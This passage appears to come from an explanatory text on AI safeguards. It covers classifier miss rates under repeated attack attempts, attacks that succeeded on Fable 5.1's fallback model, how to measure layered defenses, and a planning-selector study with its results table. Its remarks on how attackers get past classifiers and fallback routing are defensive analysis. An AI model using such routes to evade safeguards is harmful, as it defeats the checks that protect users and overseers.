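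However, a high success rate against one known technique is weak evidence that a defense will stop the next one. KataGo's defensive training stopped the original ring attack but failed against variations of it. Even a fixed technique can work if an attacker keeps trying. If a classifier misses one attempt in 200 and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and a developer can ban an account that triggers many flags.

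Safety also depends on what happens after a check activates. paddo reports that in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. A shield replaces an unsafe action with one proved safe within the shield's model. A language-model safeguard that diverts a request to another model has no such proof, so the user's protection depends on the second model's training. The harm may be smaller because the second model is less capable, but refusing clearly dangerous requests would be safer.

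### The missing comparison

Deployment records rarely show what would have happened without the check. When a classifier blocks a request, the log doesn't show whether the model would have refused anyway, and a harmful request that the classifier misses may not be marked as harmful in the log.

This makes the value of a second safeguard hard to estimate. Suppose the trained model complies with 10% of harmful requests and the classifier misses 5%. If their failures are independent, 0.5% of harmful requests get through both. If the model complies with every request that the classifier misses, 5% get through. A request disguised in an unfamiliar way could get past both, so tests on familiar attacks may overstate how safe the combination is against new ones.

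Ordinary use of Fable and Mythos doesn't quite provide the missing comparison. Anthropic vets the organizations that use Mythos, so they probably make fewer malicious requests than the public. Mythos also keeps some safeguards. People who expect a block may also phrase a request differently or never send it. So a lower rate of misuse on Mythos wouldn't mean the checks on Fable were unnecessary.

A developer could learn more by replaying a random sample of blocked requests through the unprotected model in a closed test and having people grade the answers. The developer would also need to grade a sample of requests that the classifier allowed, to find any it should have blocked. Removing the check for randomly chosen users would give clearer evidence but would be hard to justify where one failure could do serious harm.

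### Searching only when the policy is unsure

Simulated tasks allow this comparison and also show how a system can learn when extra computation is worthwhile. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a selector that repeatedly chooses between a fast policy and a slower planner. The planner uses an exact model of the environment and can look a short, medium or long way ahead.

The fast policy is a group of four networks that learned to copy the planner on half of the tasks, usually 10 out of 20. The other half were out-of-distribution. Each action takes one unit of time, and planning adds half a unit per planned step. A ten-step plan therefore takes 15 units, including planning, so the policy is the better choice only if it can make the same progress in fewer than 15 steps.

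The selector's inputs are the policy's uncertainty, the distance to the goal and the selector's previous choice, along with a short history of all three. It doesn't receive the full state of the environment, because it could then fail on unfamiliar states just as the policy does. Reinforcement learning trains it to reach the goal as quickly as possible.

The next table gives the average time taken in five environments, where lower is better. The fixed planner uses whichever of the three planning ranges did best in each environment.

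| Environment | Policy only | Best fixed planner | Learned selector | Selector's choices that used the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push, a simple Sokoban | 133.0 | 44.7 | 24.3 | 44% |
| DoorKey, finding a key and opening a door | 135.2 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 24% |
| Fetch, moving a robot arm around obstacles | 132.4 | 30.0 | 12.2 | 77% |
| Maze | 56.2 | 24.5 | 19.3 | 51% |
| Navigation, with continuous movement | 140.8 | 41.2 | 39.6 | 20% |

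The selector did best everywhere, but its advantage over the best fixed planner was small in DoorKey and Navigation. In Fetch, it relied mostly on a policy that did badly by itself. Labiosa and Hanna think the policy partly generalized to the new tasks but needed some planning to finish them.

The selector stopped using the planner altogether when the policy had trained on every task. It also planned less when the penalty for planning was higher or when random errors disturbed the agent's movements, since errors build up over a long plan. In another experiment, the policy kept learning from the planner's actions in three of the environments, and the selector gradually shifted to using the policy alone. As a result, the planner produced training data mainly in situations the policy had not yet learned to handle.

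### Does the uncertainty survive the shift?

Without the uncertainty score, the average time cost in these tests rose from 24.1 to 36.8, with most of the increase in Box Push, where a wrong move can make the puzzle impossible to solve. But the selector appears to have been trained on the same 20 tasks used to test it. Half of those tasks were new to the policy, but the selector would already have learned what the policy's uncertainty looked like on them. It is still unknown whether the score would remain informative under a further shift.

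There are reasons for doubt. For tasks with a fixed set of moves, Labiosa and Hanna average the four networks' probabilities and compute the entropy, a measure of how spread out they are:

u = −Σ P(a) log P(a)

If all four networks confidently choose the same wrong move, u is close to zero, so the selector doesn't detect the mistake. If two confidently choose one move and two confidently choose another, u is 0.69. It is also 0.69 if all four rate two good moves as equally likely, so the score can indicate a risk when the choice is harmless and planning would add little.

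Networks that learn from the same data may make the same mistakes, as the repeated CoinRun training runs showed. In language models, confidence can be misleading. In one case, choosing a distilled student's most confident answer made attacks succeed far more often.

Recent history may remain more reliable than the uncertainty score because it reflects what happened. Removing it hurt performance more than removing the uncertainty score did, raising the average time cost to 43.5. In Navigation, the policy sometimes got stuck on objects, and the selector seemed to detect this and switch to planning. An agent that can undo its mistakes can use lack of progress as a warning. In Box Push, the warning may come too late, and an assistant that answers a question once has no record of progress to use.

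For the citation assistant, the developer could run best-of-16 only when two quick answers disagree. That would save computation, but the assistant might invent the same plausible reference in both answers, and then the search would not run. The database lookup takes little computation and doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so she should run it on every answer and use best-of-16 only when the quick answers disagree.
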